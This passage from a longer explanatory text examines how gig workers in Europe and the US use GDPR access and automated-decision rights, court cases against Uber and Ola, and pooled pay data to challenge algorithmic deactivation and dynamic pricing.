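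Uber's promise of a real person helps only if that person can reach a different conclusion from the software. The Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber in 2026, has published the most detailed guidance on this. The guidance concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts the use of software to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects without meaningful human involvement. The consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), deals mainly with people who step in before a decision is final, but the authority considers the same points relevant to a review afterwards. It published the final version in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

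A reviewer needs information that the software did not use. In one of the authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and a person notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who saw only McDougall's pattern of orders would probably find it as suspicious as the software did, but asking him about it might have brought up the coffee.

A reviewer who first sees the label "potential fraudster", or a risk score in red, may let that influence how she reads everything else. The authority also wants reviewers to understand how the algorithm works and how often it makes mistakes. It sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns that daily targets can leave reviewers too little time.

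A reviewer's authority to change a decision is harder to check from outside, because it may exist formally but not in practice. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into profiles, which advisers were allowed to change. But their handbook warned that the system recorded every correction, and one adviser recalled a trainer saying that the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely changed a profile, and Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* gives heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidance as further reasons. Human Rights Watch describes a similar problem at US platforms, where appeals often go to call-centre workers with little power to overturn a decision. A Dutch court has also found that human review at Uber was largely symbolic.

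If reviewers in the example sided with the detector more often, so that only 30% of the honest workers who appealed won, the platform would restore 59 accounts instead of 158, and its reversal rate would drop to 3% of all flags. Management could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the detector.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests a better test: slipping deliberately wrong outputs into the reviewers' work to see whether they catch them. It also expects organisations to track complaints and overrides, and to adjust the algorithm when these reveal a problem. The EDPS goes further and recommends that the people supervising a system be able to pause all of it, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. A reviewer who can only reopen one account at a time can correct individual decisions but can't fix a fault that affects many of them.

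### Whether people correct the software

Researchers have long worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. In an experiment that researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. This is discouraging for appeals, because a reviewer may see thousands of flags and seldom find out which decisions were wrong.

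*Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, reviews several other experiments that found much less deference. In one, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. People can also be selective about when they defer. Staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The staff presumably had other information about the families, which the Dutch guidance asks for.

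People who ignore an AI system's advice may still make unfair decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system designed to be fair and others got a discriminatory one, and they were equally likely to follow either. EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission group that reported on the project, found that the professionals largely ignored the advice and followed their own prejudices, for instance about which nationalities were reliable.

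None of these experiments tested the people who decide platform appeals. These reviewers start from their own employer's accusation against someone who has an obvious reason to deny it, so I expect them to defer to the AI more than a manager choosing between job applicants would.

### The case for suspending first

Platforms have a serious argument for suspending drivers before anyone has reviewed the evidence. If a driver is drunk, or a stranger is using the account of someone with a clean record, the next passenger may be in danger within minutes. A wrongly suspended driver loses money, which the platform could repay. Uber also says the law can require it to put an account on hold while it investigates a report of impairment.

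The detector in the example gives a rough way to test this. If each honest worker it suspends loses $100 a day, the 990 of them lose $99,000 a day, so immediate suspension is worthwhile only if the 950 real offenders would otherwise do more than about $104 of harm each per day. A drunk driver could easily do that much harm, but a courier who pads the length of his deliveries probably could not. The platform could also withhold the courier's disputed payments while it investigated.

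The argument also supports a fast suspension much better than a slow review. Each extra day costs the honest workers another $99,000 without making passengers safer. McDougall waited three months for a first answer, which cost him roughly $5,000. Platforms could repay the lost earnings of people they later clear, which would give them a reason to suspend fewer people and review cases faster. But they would also have a reason not to clear anyone, so someone outside the platform might have to check the refusals. In Washington State, for instance, drivers may have the right to outside representation in an appeal, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*.

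Platforms often treat fraud the same way as danger. In Virginia, Uber can immediately restrict drivers for "serious misconduct", which it defines as conduct that it deems dangerous, fraudulent or discriminatory, or that is otherwise threatening enough. Some fraud, such as renting out an account, does threaten passengers. But Uber also counts waiting too long to mark an order as delivered as fraud, which is a much weaker reason to remove a courier immediately.

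Platforms can also argue that cheats would exploit any rule they disclosed, which is a fair reason to keep exact thresholds secret but not to hide everything. A courier who knew that the software flagged more than 20 cancellations a week, for example, could stop at 20. But Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), available from Minnesota's labour department, discloses that the company treats several devices online at once under the same account as a sign of identity fraud. Telling one courier which of his own deliveries looked suspicious would reveal less than publishing the rule, and Uber already commits to sending couriers in Seattle the evidence against them.

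Secrecy is easier to justify when the evidence comes from a passenger who reported an assault, since the details could identify her. But many other complaints are about money. Uber acknowledges that some customers make false reports to get a refund, and it tries to filter these out. In 2023 it also acknowledged that drivers sometimes felt it sided with customers. This fits Hirschman's argument, because an unhappy customer can take her orders elsewhere.

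### When there is no decision to appeal

All of these procedures begin with a notice. A freelance designer might get most of her work from clients who search an online marketplace. If the software moves her from the first page of results to the fourth without telling her, her account still works and she notices only that fewer people write to her, which could be a slow month. Without a notice, she cannot name a decision to appeal or the day the software made it.

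The delivery company Shipt offers its best-paid orders to the workers with the highest average over their last 50 ratings. Elizabeth S., who shopped for Shipt in Michigan, told Human Rights Watch that her offers fell sharply after two customers gave her four stars out of five. She usually made $200 on a Sunday, but that week she made less than $150. If all her other ratings were fives, the two fours would have lowered her average only to 4.96. She appealed against one of them, and Shipt rejected the appeal. She could at least see that rating, but she had no way to appeal against the ranking that reduced her work because of it.

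Instacart, another grocery delivery company, used a similar ranking until May 2022. It then gave everyone with a rating of at least 4.7 the same priority, while other workers saw orders a few minutes later. This system correction helped people who had never complained, though it is unclear whether complaints contributed to it. Two months later, Instacart changed the rule again and gave the highest priority to workers who also completed the most deliveries.

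Some rankings have no cut-off that a worker could aim for. Uber matches drivers with riders partly by predicting who is likely to accept a trip, and DoorDash makes similar predictions about its couriers. A courier might get fewer offers because they turned down badly paid orders, or just because they are in a quiet part of town. Uber's Review Center covers drivers who lose access to a whole category of trips, but not those who only get fewer offers.

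A Nepali delivery worker in the United Arab Emirates told Human Rights Watch that when groups of couriers waited for orders in the same place, some got one trip after another while others sat idle for hours. They could see that the app was treating them differently, but none of them knew why, and nobody had sent them a decision.

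## Suing for data about automated deactivation

In the European Union, a worker may be able to legally demand an explanation when an app closes her account or cuts her orders. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask a company what data it holds about her and, in some cases, how its software used that data. Article 22 limits which decisions a company may leave to software. Starting in 2020, drivers tested both articles in a series of cases in Amsterdam against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

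### From a data request to a challenge

A worker usually begins with a data access request under Article 15. She doesn't have to pay or give a reason, and the platform normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complicated. It must give her a copy of her personal data, which for a driver might include trips, ratings, location records and passengers' complaints.

Under Article 15(1)(h), the platform must tell her whether it makes automated decisions about her. If it does, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. That information might show her something a copy of her location records would not, such as that the software treats a run of very short trips as a sign of fraud.

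Article 22 restricts the decision itself if software alone made it and it has legal effects on her or affects her about as seriously. Losing the account she earns her living from very probably has such an effect. A company may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on the contract or on her agreement, it must at least let her contest the decision, give her side and ask for a human to step in.

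A platform would probably rely on the contract exception, which the European Commission has proposed to reword, and argue that it cannot police millions of trips by hand. The conditions are stricter if the software uses sensitive data, such as biometric data that identify a person. A platform that closes accounts after a failed face match may therefore be unable to use the contract exception.

Suppose a platform gives each courier a fraud score and closes any account that reaches 70 points. One courier has 75 points: 40 because a single customer placed many of his orders, 20 because his deliveries took longer than the GPS estimate, and 15 for signing in on a new phone. His notice gives only "fraudulent activity" as the reason. He might truthfully reply that he has never rented out his account, but that wouldn't help him. If he knew what the points were for, he could explain that the customer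 buys coffee several times a day. Without those 40 points, he would have scored 35 and kept his account.

He also needs to know whether a person looked at the score before the platform closed his account, because otherwise he cannot tell whether Article 22 applies. So he needs the information from Article 15 before he can make much use of Article 22. Even if he wins, he may get only a new decision, because the platform could ask a member of staff to review the same 75 points, hear about the coffee and close the account again.

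### The first rulings

In the summer of 2020, a group of British drivers asked a court in Amsterdam to make Uber hand over their data. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain and use their data. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber and Ola control drivers' data from the Netherlands. The law firm Clifford Chance (2020) pointed out that companies would have no clear guidance on how much of an algorithm they had to explain until an appeal court or a regulator gave it.

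In October 2020, four drivers, three British and one Portuguese, sued Uber for closing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020). Uber had accused one driver of irregular trips associated with fraud and another of using software to manipulate the app. Uber denied that an algorithm alone had removed them.

The ruling that first attracted wide attention came from a separate case. On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had deactivated a group of drivers by solely automated decisions, according to the judgment quoted on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law professor's site. The court ordered Uber to take them back. The privacy association IAPP reports that the group consisted of five British drivers and one Dutch driver, so they were not the four who had sued in October. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam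 Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) appears to treat the two cases as one.

The court gave this judgment by default because Uber had not appeared. A Dutch court normally grants a claim in that situation unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so the judges never tested whether software alone had removed the six drivers. Uber said in April that it had not known about the case and would contest the judgment. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). Neither the outcome of Uber's challenge nor whether the six drivers got their accounts back seems to be public.

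In March 2021 the same court decided three cases in which the companies did defend themselves. Uber told the judges that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, so the four drivers from the October case could not rely on Article 22.

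In the case about access to data, the drivers wanted to know how Uber's software matched them with passengers. The court decided that the matching did not affect them seriously enough to require an explanation, but it ordered Uber to show them their ratings for individual trips without identifying the passengers.

The drivers who sued Ola were more successful. The court treated the deductions Ola's software had made from drivers' earnings as a solely automated decision, and ruled that Ola had to explain its logic. No Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

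Uber and Ola also argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted evidence for other disputes and planned to pool their data, but the court disagreed. It held that a person may ask for data simply because a company is processing it, and that wanting to use the data in an employment case did not make the drivers' request abusive, as Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported. If the companies had won this argument, a union could hardly have organised such requests.

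### The appeals

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three cases on 4 April 2023. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* gives the number of drivers in each appeal.

| Case | Drivers in the appeal | District court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, closed accounts | 4 | Staff were meaningfully involved, so Article 22 did not apply | Uber had not shown that staff did more than a token review. It had to explain its decisions, except to one driver |
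| Uber, access to data | 6 | Matching did not affect drivers seriously enough. Uber had to show individual ratings | Uber had to explain its matching and pricing too |
| Ola | 3 | Ola had to explain automated deductions from pay | The court granted most of the requests, which covered fraud scores, earnings profiles and the allocation of rides |

In the case about closed accounts, Uber again relied on its risk team in Kraków. The district court had accepted Uber's description of its procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure affected decisions. It found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers before Uber removed them. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures of cases in which staff had contacted a driver after a temporary block and let the conversation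 influence the final decision.

WageIndicator, a database of labour information, then lists the opposite conclusion as part of the ruling, saying that people had been meaningfully involved in every case. The district court found this in 2021, but the appeal court overturned that finding, as Fountain Court Chambers (2023) confirms. Jacob Turner, a barrister at the chambers, had assisted the drivers' side.

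Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on the three judgments, that the court refused one driver's request in the case about closed accounts. For the other drivers in that case, Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level". In the Ola case, the judges wanted information complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision.

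This went further than some scholars thought the law required. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that Article 15(1)(h) entitled people only to a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decision. On their reading, the courier with 75 points could learn that the platform uses order patterns to detect fraud, but not that his own orders had led the platform to deactivate his account. Others replied that people cannot contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Metikoš thinks the appeal court agreed with them.

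But the court ordered Uber to provide information, not to take anyone back. Uber could have complied in full and kept every account closed.

### The penalty for not explaining

Uber gave one of the remaining three drivers an explanation that the district court considered sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*. The other two, one from the UK and one from Portugal, went back to court. Uber had sent them more detail about the human review, which the appeal judges had dismissed as symbolic. But it told them nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors and logic behind the automated part of the decision, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. ADCU was on the winning side, but its account quotes the judge at some length.

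On 5 October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber had not complied and owed the two drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day until it did. At that rate, €584,000 covers 146 days, so the penalty had been running since about mid-May. Uber had argued again that the decisions were not automated and that an explanation would endanger its security and trade secrets. The judge rejected this and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business and revenue model. She refused to cap the penalty because she thought it could give Uber enough incentive to comply.

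The penalty of €4,000 a day may have been too small to make Uber comply. Uber's revenue in 2023 was about $37 billion, so the company took in that amount roughly every four seconds. How much Uber gained by holding out matters more than its revenue. The penalty comes to about €1.5 million a year. If Uber believed that explaining its fraud detection would help cheats take an extra €10 million a year, or would oblige it to write similar explanations for thousands of other drivers, paying would have been cheaper. The court set the penalty for two drivers' requests, but Uber used the same kind of fraud detection on many more.

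There is no public sign that Uber paid the money, that the two drivers received their explanation, or that any of the four got their accounts back. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, keeps a record of the case, and as of July 2026 the latest entry was the October 2023 ruling. Uber may have complied later or settled privately.

More is known about Uber's practices in general. In May 2025 the Dutch National Contact Point, which handles complaints about multinational companies under OECD guidelines, found that the way Uber deactivated drivers still fell short on transparency and on effective ways to complain, according to the OECD. The finding did not concern the four drivers. But this finding, two years after the appeal judgments, and the Dutch regulator's 2026 fine both make it hard to argue that the judgments had fixed the system.

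### When a score counts as a decision

The Amsterdam appeal court interpreted Article 15(1)(h) as requiring a company to explain the logic only of decisions that fall under Article 22, which means decisions that software makes alone. A driver may therefore have to show that no person was meaningfully involved before she can get the information that would show it.

The court made this easier for drivers by expecting Uber to prove that its review was real. In lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), the law professor Gerrit-Jan Zwenne asked whether the judgment partly reversed the burden of proof. Such a reversal would help drivers considerably, since only the platform knows what its reviewers saw and how often they disagreed with the software.

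Metikoš prefers a broader reading. Article 15(1)(h) requires companies to give an explanation "at least" in Article 22 cases, which leaves room for others, and in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered one although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, people have no right to an explanation when an algorithm largely determines a decision but a human makes the final one, as when a reviewer opens a case already marked as fraud and confirms it.

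The EU Court of Justice addressed a similar gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a loan applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had worked out their credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in outline, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

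The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges worried that applicants would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could say that it had not refused anyone a loan. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if no one complains.

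Suppose a platform's reviewers confirm 97 of every 100 fraud flags. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling, the flag might count as the decision, and the platform could not avoid Article 22 by adding a person who nearly always agrees. A court might not extend the ruling this far, because SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, whereas a platform produces and reviews its own flags. Reviewers may also agree with 97 flags because 97 are correct, so a court would still have to look at what the reviewers do.

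The EU's AI Act may eventually fill part of the gap. Metikoš pointed out in 2023 that the draft gave affected people no right to an explanation. The final Act, adopted in 2024, includes one for many high-risk systems, a category that covers software for allocating work and ending work relationships. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, provided that the decision relied on the system's output and had serious enough effects.

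### Trade secrets

Uber and Ola argued that explaining their algorithms would compromise their trade secrets. Dutch law lets a company refuse an access request when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The appeal court decided that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could disclose some of the information and still protect their secrets. Uber could still make the initial decision about what to withhold, and two drivers had to sue again to dispute it.

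The EU Court of Justice gave a fuller answer on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check rated them a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be.

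If a company claims that some of this is secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country's law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, which Austrian law did.

Giving the courier with 75 points a printout of the scoring formula would satisfy neither court, because he probably could not work out from it which of his deliveries had counted. The Amsterdam judgment entitles him to an explanation such as "repeat orders from one customer weighed most, then delivery times, then the new phone". Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the platform could say that he would have kept his account without the repeat orders, which would also tell him what he has to rebut.

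Neither answer gives him the threshold of 70 points, but a group of cheats who collected hundreds of such explanations could work out roughly where it lies. A union would need to collect the same explanations, though, to find out that the software keeps mistaking regular customers for accomplices. A judge who has seen the whole formula could order the platform to disclose the factors but let it withhold the exact points and the threshold. That would make the cheats' work harder without hurting the union much.

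A judge can strike that balance only if somebody brings a case. The Austrian customer had already won a ruling that Dun & Bradstreet owed them the information. The dispute reached the EU court because the city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling.

### Whether explanations change anything

Edwards and Veale predicted much of this in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), written before the GDPR took effect. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people have a remedy because they have a right to an explanation. Most people have too little time, money and expertise to make use of an explanation. They compared the problem to online consent, which gives users a formal choice that few can exercise meaningfully. They also doubted that explaining one person's result would reveal faults that affect a whole group, such as discrimination.

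The four Uber drivers' experience largely supports them. Almost three years after they sued, one had an adequate explanation, two were still waiting and the court had refused the fourth. None is known to have got an account back, so the Amsterdam litigation seems to have done very little to correct individual decisions. A driver who had been earning €500 a week and found no other work would have lost more than €75,000 by then. Few people could afford to wait that long for an answer that might not restore their income.

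*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) reviews a much wider range of cases, decided by courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It confirms that people use the right and that some win. But the disputes were about basic questions, such as which decisions the right covers, how much a company must reveal and how to weigh this against its secrets. A driver who wants to know why she lost her account may therefore first have to pay for a legal argument about what Article 15 means. Because the review examines how courts and authorities interpreted the law, it cannot show how often an explanation led a company to reverse a decision. It also leaves out people who gave up when a company ignored them, and people who got a good answer without complaining to anyone.

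Edwards and Veale's objection is weaker for an organised group. The Amsterdam drivers did not have to find the expertise alone, because a union and Worker Info Exchange supported them. After the rulings of March 2021, ADCU encouraged all gig workers to register with Worker Info Exchange for a group request. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* describes the cases as strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits that people bring partly to change the position of others. A ruling that took four drivers three years to get may not be worth the effort for them alone, but may still be worthwhile if thousands of others can cite it.

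Later workers can now cite an appeal judgment that requires a platform to prove its human review is real, and another court has confirmed that a union may help them ask for data. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* sets out a collective claim over pay that uses trip records obtained through access requests. Workers who pool the explanations they receive could also reveal faults that a single explanation cannot. A courier who learns that repeat orders raised his fraud score has an argument for his own appeal, but if 40 couriers out of 50 learn the same thing, they have good reason to think that the detector is wrong.

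It is less clear whether the judgments made Uber change its system. Its current appeals process, if it works as promised, would address some of the appeal court's criticisms. But no public evidence connects that process to the Amsterdam cases, and Uber may have adopted it because of new laws elsewhere or for its own reasons.

Platforms could respond to the judgments by letting reviewers hear from drivers and overrule the software, which would help drivers and might also help the platforms in court. They could instead keep better records of the same weak review, which might make it look more convincing in court the next time a driver sues but wouldn't help drivers.

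## What workers do with the data once they have it

Brahim Ben Ali, from near Lille, France, drove for Uber from 2015 to 2019, sometimes for 60 to 70 hours a week. He noticed that other drivers earned more than he did and asked Uber for all the data it held about him. Uber refused each request or met it only in part, he told Swissinfo (*Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*). Even a complete file would have covered only his own trips and pay, so he also needed other drivers' files to find out why they earned more. His union later began working with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers use their data rights.

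### From one file to evidence about a system

Suppose a driver's pay falls from £18 to £16 an hour after the platform changes its pricing software. The software may be responsible, or she may have had a run of badly paid trips. If chance typically moves one driver's monthly average by £4 an hour, it moves the average of 100 drivers by only about £0.40, as long as their luck is independent. A £2 drop in the average of all 100 is therefore very unlikely to be bad luck.

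A drop in earnings shared by 100 drivers could still have a cause other than the software. If the platform recruited thousands of new drivers in the same month, all 100 would wait longer between trips and earn less. Collecting more drivers' files doesn't solve this problem. Analysts need a comparison group that the software change did not affect, or at least good information about what else changed.

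Many workers have to request their files, and the platform has to send them, before anyone can compare the data. Article 15 of the GDPR gives drivers in Europe a right to their data, but in 2020 James Farrar, the director of Worker Info Exchange, accused Uber of deliberately blocking drivers who wanted to put theirs into a shared trust, The National reported. An organisation that drivers trust then has to store the files, which may hold years of location records, and turn them into usable tables for analysts. All of this costs money long before it helps a driver, and drivers who send nothing benefit equally if the platform later raises everyone's pay.

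The drivers who take part may also differ from those who don't. If new software cut pay for 40% of drivers, and those drivers were three times as likely as the others to send in their files, they would make up two-thirds of the pool. An analyst who treated the pool as typical would overstate how many drivers lost pay.

### The study of Uber's pay in the UK

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed the files of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years. Each driver signed an affidavit that allowed the organisation to request and receive data on their behalf.

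The study examined what happened when Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Uber used to base fares on time and distance and keep a fixed commission, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began using software in London that sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and by that summer it had extended the system across the UK. It also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid, so drivers could no longer work out Uber's share of a fare, known as the take rate. But the files Uber sent in response to access requests did include fares.

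The data were hard to use, though. A typical response contained 40 to 45 files, with no trip number to link a payment to a journey, so the researchers matched the two by timestamp. From February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare held something else for a year, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's share for the 12 months just before dynamic pricing. Instead, they compared the new system with the fixed commission of earlier years.

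To protect drivers' privacy, staff at Worker Info Exchange first processed the files on a laptop that only a senior colleague could use. Software then removed names and replaced each driver's number with a code before the researchers received the data.

Fifteen drivers helped decide what to measure. They cared a great deal about waiting time, which Uber does not count as work. An employment tribunal had decided that it does count, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in 2021. Between 2020 and 2024, the drivers in the study earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition, but £15.98 if waiting counts. Drivers called the lower line on the graph "the real line". Both hourly figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

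| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay including waiting, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay excluding waiting, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of a fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of a fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of a driver's trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

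Uber's average share of a fare stayed the same while the amount it kept rose by 38%, because it now takes a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share per trip is 25%, but it has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. On some trips Uber took more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Part of the 38% may be inflation, because Binns and colleagues say they adjusted the pay figures for rising prices but don't say so for this figure.

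Of the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07, apparently before any adjustment for inflation. Drivers also waited longer between trips, and in most months since 2023 they spent more time waiting than driving passengers.

The weakest result concerns how predictable drivers' pay is. The researchers trained a model to predict pay from more than 60 details of each trip, such as distance and time of day, and tested it on other years. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. The researchers concluded that drivers' old knowledge of what a trip should pay might no longer help them. But a model trained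 on 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If dynamic pricing had broken the old patterns, those older models should have failed too. Changes in what Uber recorded may account for some of the drop.

The sample covers about 0.3% of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who had had trouble with the platform may have been more likely to join. The sample had a similar mix of men and women to other data on drivers, but was somewhat younger. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time. Drivers in the study complained about a wave of new recruits. The results on how Uber splits each fare are stronger, because they come from Uber's records of fares and payments.

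Uber told the BBC that some of the claims were "totally false" and that it did not recognise the figures (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The study also found a stable average. Uber added that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025. That is about £10,000 each for 100,000 drivers, but without the number of hours they worked, it doesn't show their hourly pay, which is in dispute.

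Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average share for each week. This is a small change, and there is no evidence that the study caused it. Drivers also cannot tell from a weekly average that Uber takes most from the expensive trips, as the researchers found.

### Workers without a right to their data

When the American delivery company Shipt changed how it calculated pay, its workers had no right to access their data like the one in the GDPR. Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland built the Shipt Calculator with non-profit worker groups and described it in *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022). Workers supplied screenshots of their pay, software read the figures, and the calculator combined them so that workers could compare earnings.

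The new algorithm had raised some workers' pay and lowered others', a pattern that Binns and colleagues compare with their own results. Workers would find this hard to discover alone, since each one who lost money might assume she had just had a bad week. A company could also easily hide it. If 60 out of 100 workers gain $20 a week and 40 lose $25, average pay rises by $2, and the company can truthfully announce that it is paying more.

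Screenshots show only what the app displays. A Shipt worker could screenshot her pay for an order, but not the score used to decide which orders to offer her. She also had to keep taking the screenshots, a burden that *FareShare* (2025) criticises. The tool it describes lets labour organisers collect pay records with workers' permission and estimate how much a deactivated driver has lost. Steve McDougall could work out himself that losing his Uber account cost him about $400 a week, but an organiser with hundreds of such cases needs a faster method.

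*FairFare* (2025), a newer project by Calacci and colleagues, has probably had more effect on platforms. It gives American labour organisers a tool to pool ride-hailing drivers' records and estimate the platform's share of fares. According to Binns and colleagues, it influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. The law is a system correction, and it also helps drivers who never shared data. It gives drivers a better chance to refuse a trip, but it doesn't stop a platform from taking half of the fare.

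Pooled data can also help workers decide what to ask for. *Forced volatility* (2026), a study of couriers who deliver groceries at very short notice, found that they regularly went on strike when companies changed the way couriers were paid. Base pay was the smaller part of their earnings, and they worked longer and harder to reach bonus targets with no guarantee of earning more. Couriers who saw from pooled records how few of them reached a bonus might demand higher base pay instead of a bigger bonus.

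### The collective claim against Uber

Worker Info Exchange's Dutch sister organisation, WIE International, is using drivers' pay records in a court case against Uber. In November 2025 it sent Uber a formal letter demanding an end to dynamic pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025). On 2 September 2026 WIE International filed a collective action in Amsterdam against Uber's Dutch company and its American parent.

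The summary in the Dutch court register, which WIE International wrote, makes three main allegations:

- Uber's software sets drivers' pay and decides who gets each trip without human involvement, which breaches Article 22 of the GDPR.
- Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis and without telling them enough about it.
- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States from August 2021 to November 2023 without the required safeguards.

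Uber was fined €290 million for the data transfers, but drivers received none of the money, as their union, ADCU, points out in *Fair Pay for All*.

The first allegation goes further than the earlier Amsterdam cases. In 2023 the appeal court ordered Uber to explain how it matched drivers with passengers and set prices. WIE International now argues that Uber may not automate these decisions in this way. Uber could invoke the contract exception and argue that drivers can decline offers they dislike, but WIE International denies that any exception applies.

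The claim covers everyone who has driven at least one trip through Uber's app since 1 December 2020 in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland or Romania. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026), gives the number of drivers as over 240,000. That probably counts everyone the claim covers, not just those who have signed up. Worker Info Exchange International says it represents thousands of drivers, according to La Nación's *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema*. Its sign-up page, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, also invites drivers from more than 20 other European countries, whom the claim as filed does not cover.

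WIE International hired the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate what drivers had lost, using trip records from access requests. Oxera's preliminary estimate is that 66.7% of the UK drivers in its data earned less because of the system, losing an average of £5,337 a year. In the Netherlands, 48% lost an average of €7,508 a year.

These averages cover only the drivers who lost money, leaving out a third of the UK sample and just over half of the Dutch one. The UK losses would average about £3,560 across the whole sample, or less if the other drivers gained money. Affected UK drivers lost £3.44 an hour after inflation, according to *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* (Richardson, 2026). At that rate, a loss of £5,337 corresponds to about 30 hours of work a week, so someone who drives only at weekends would have lost much less.

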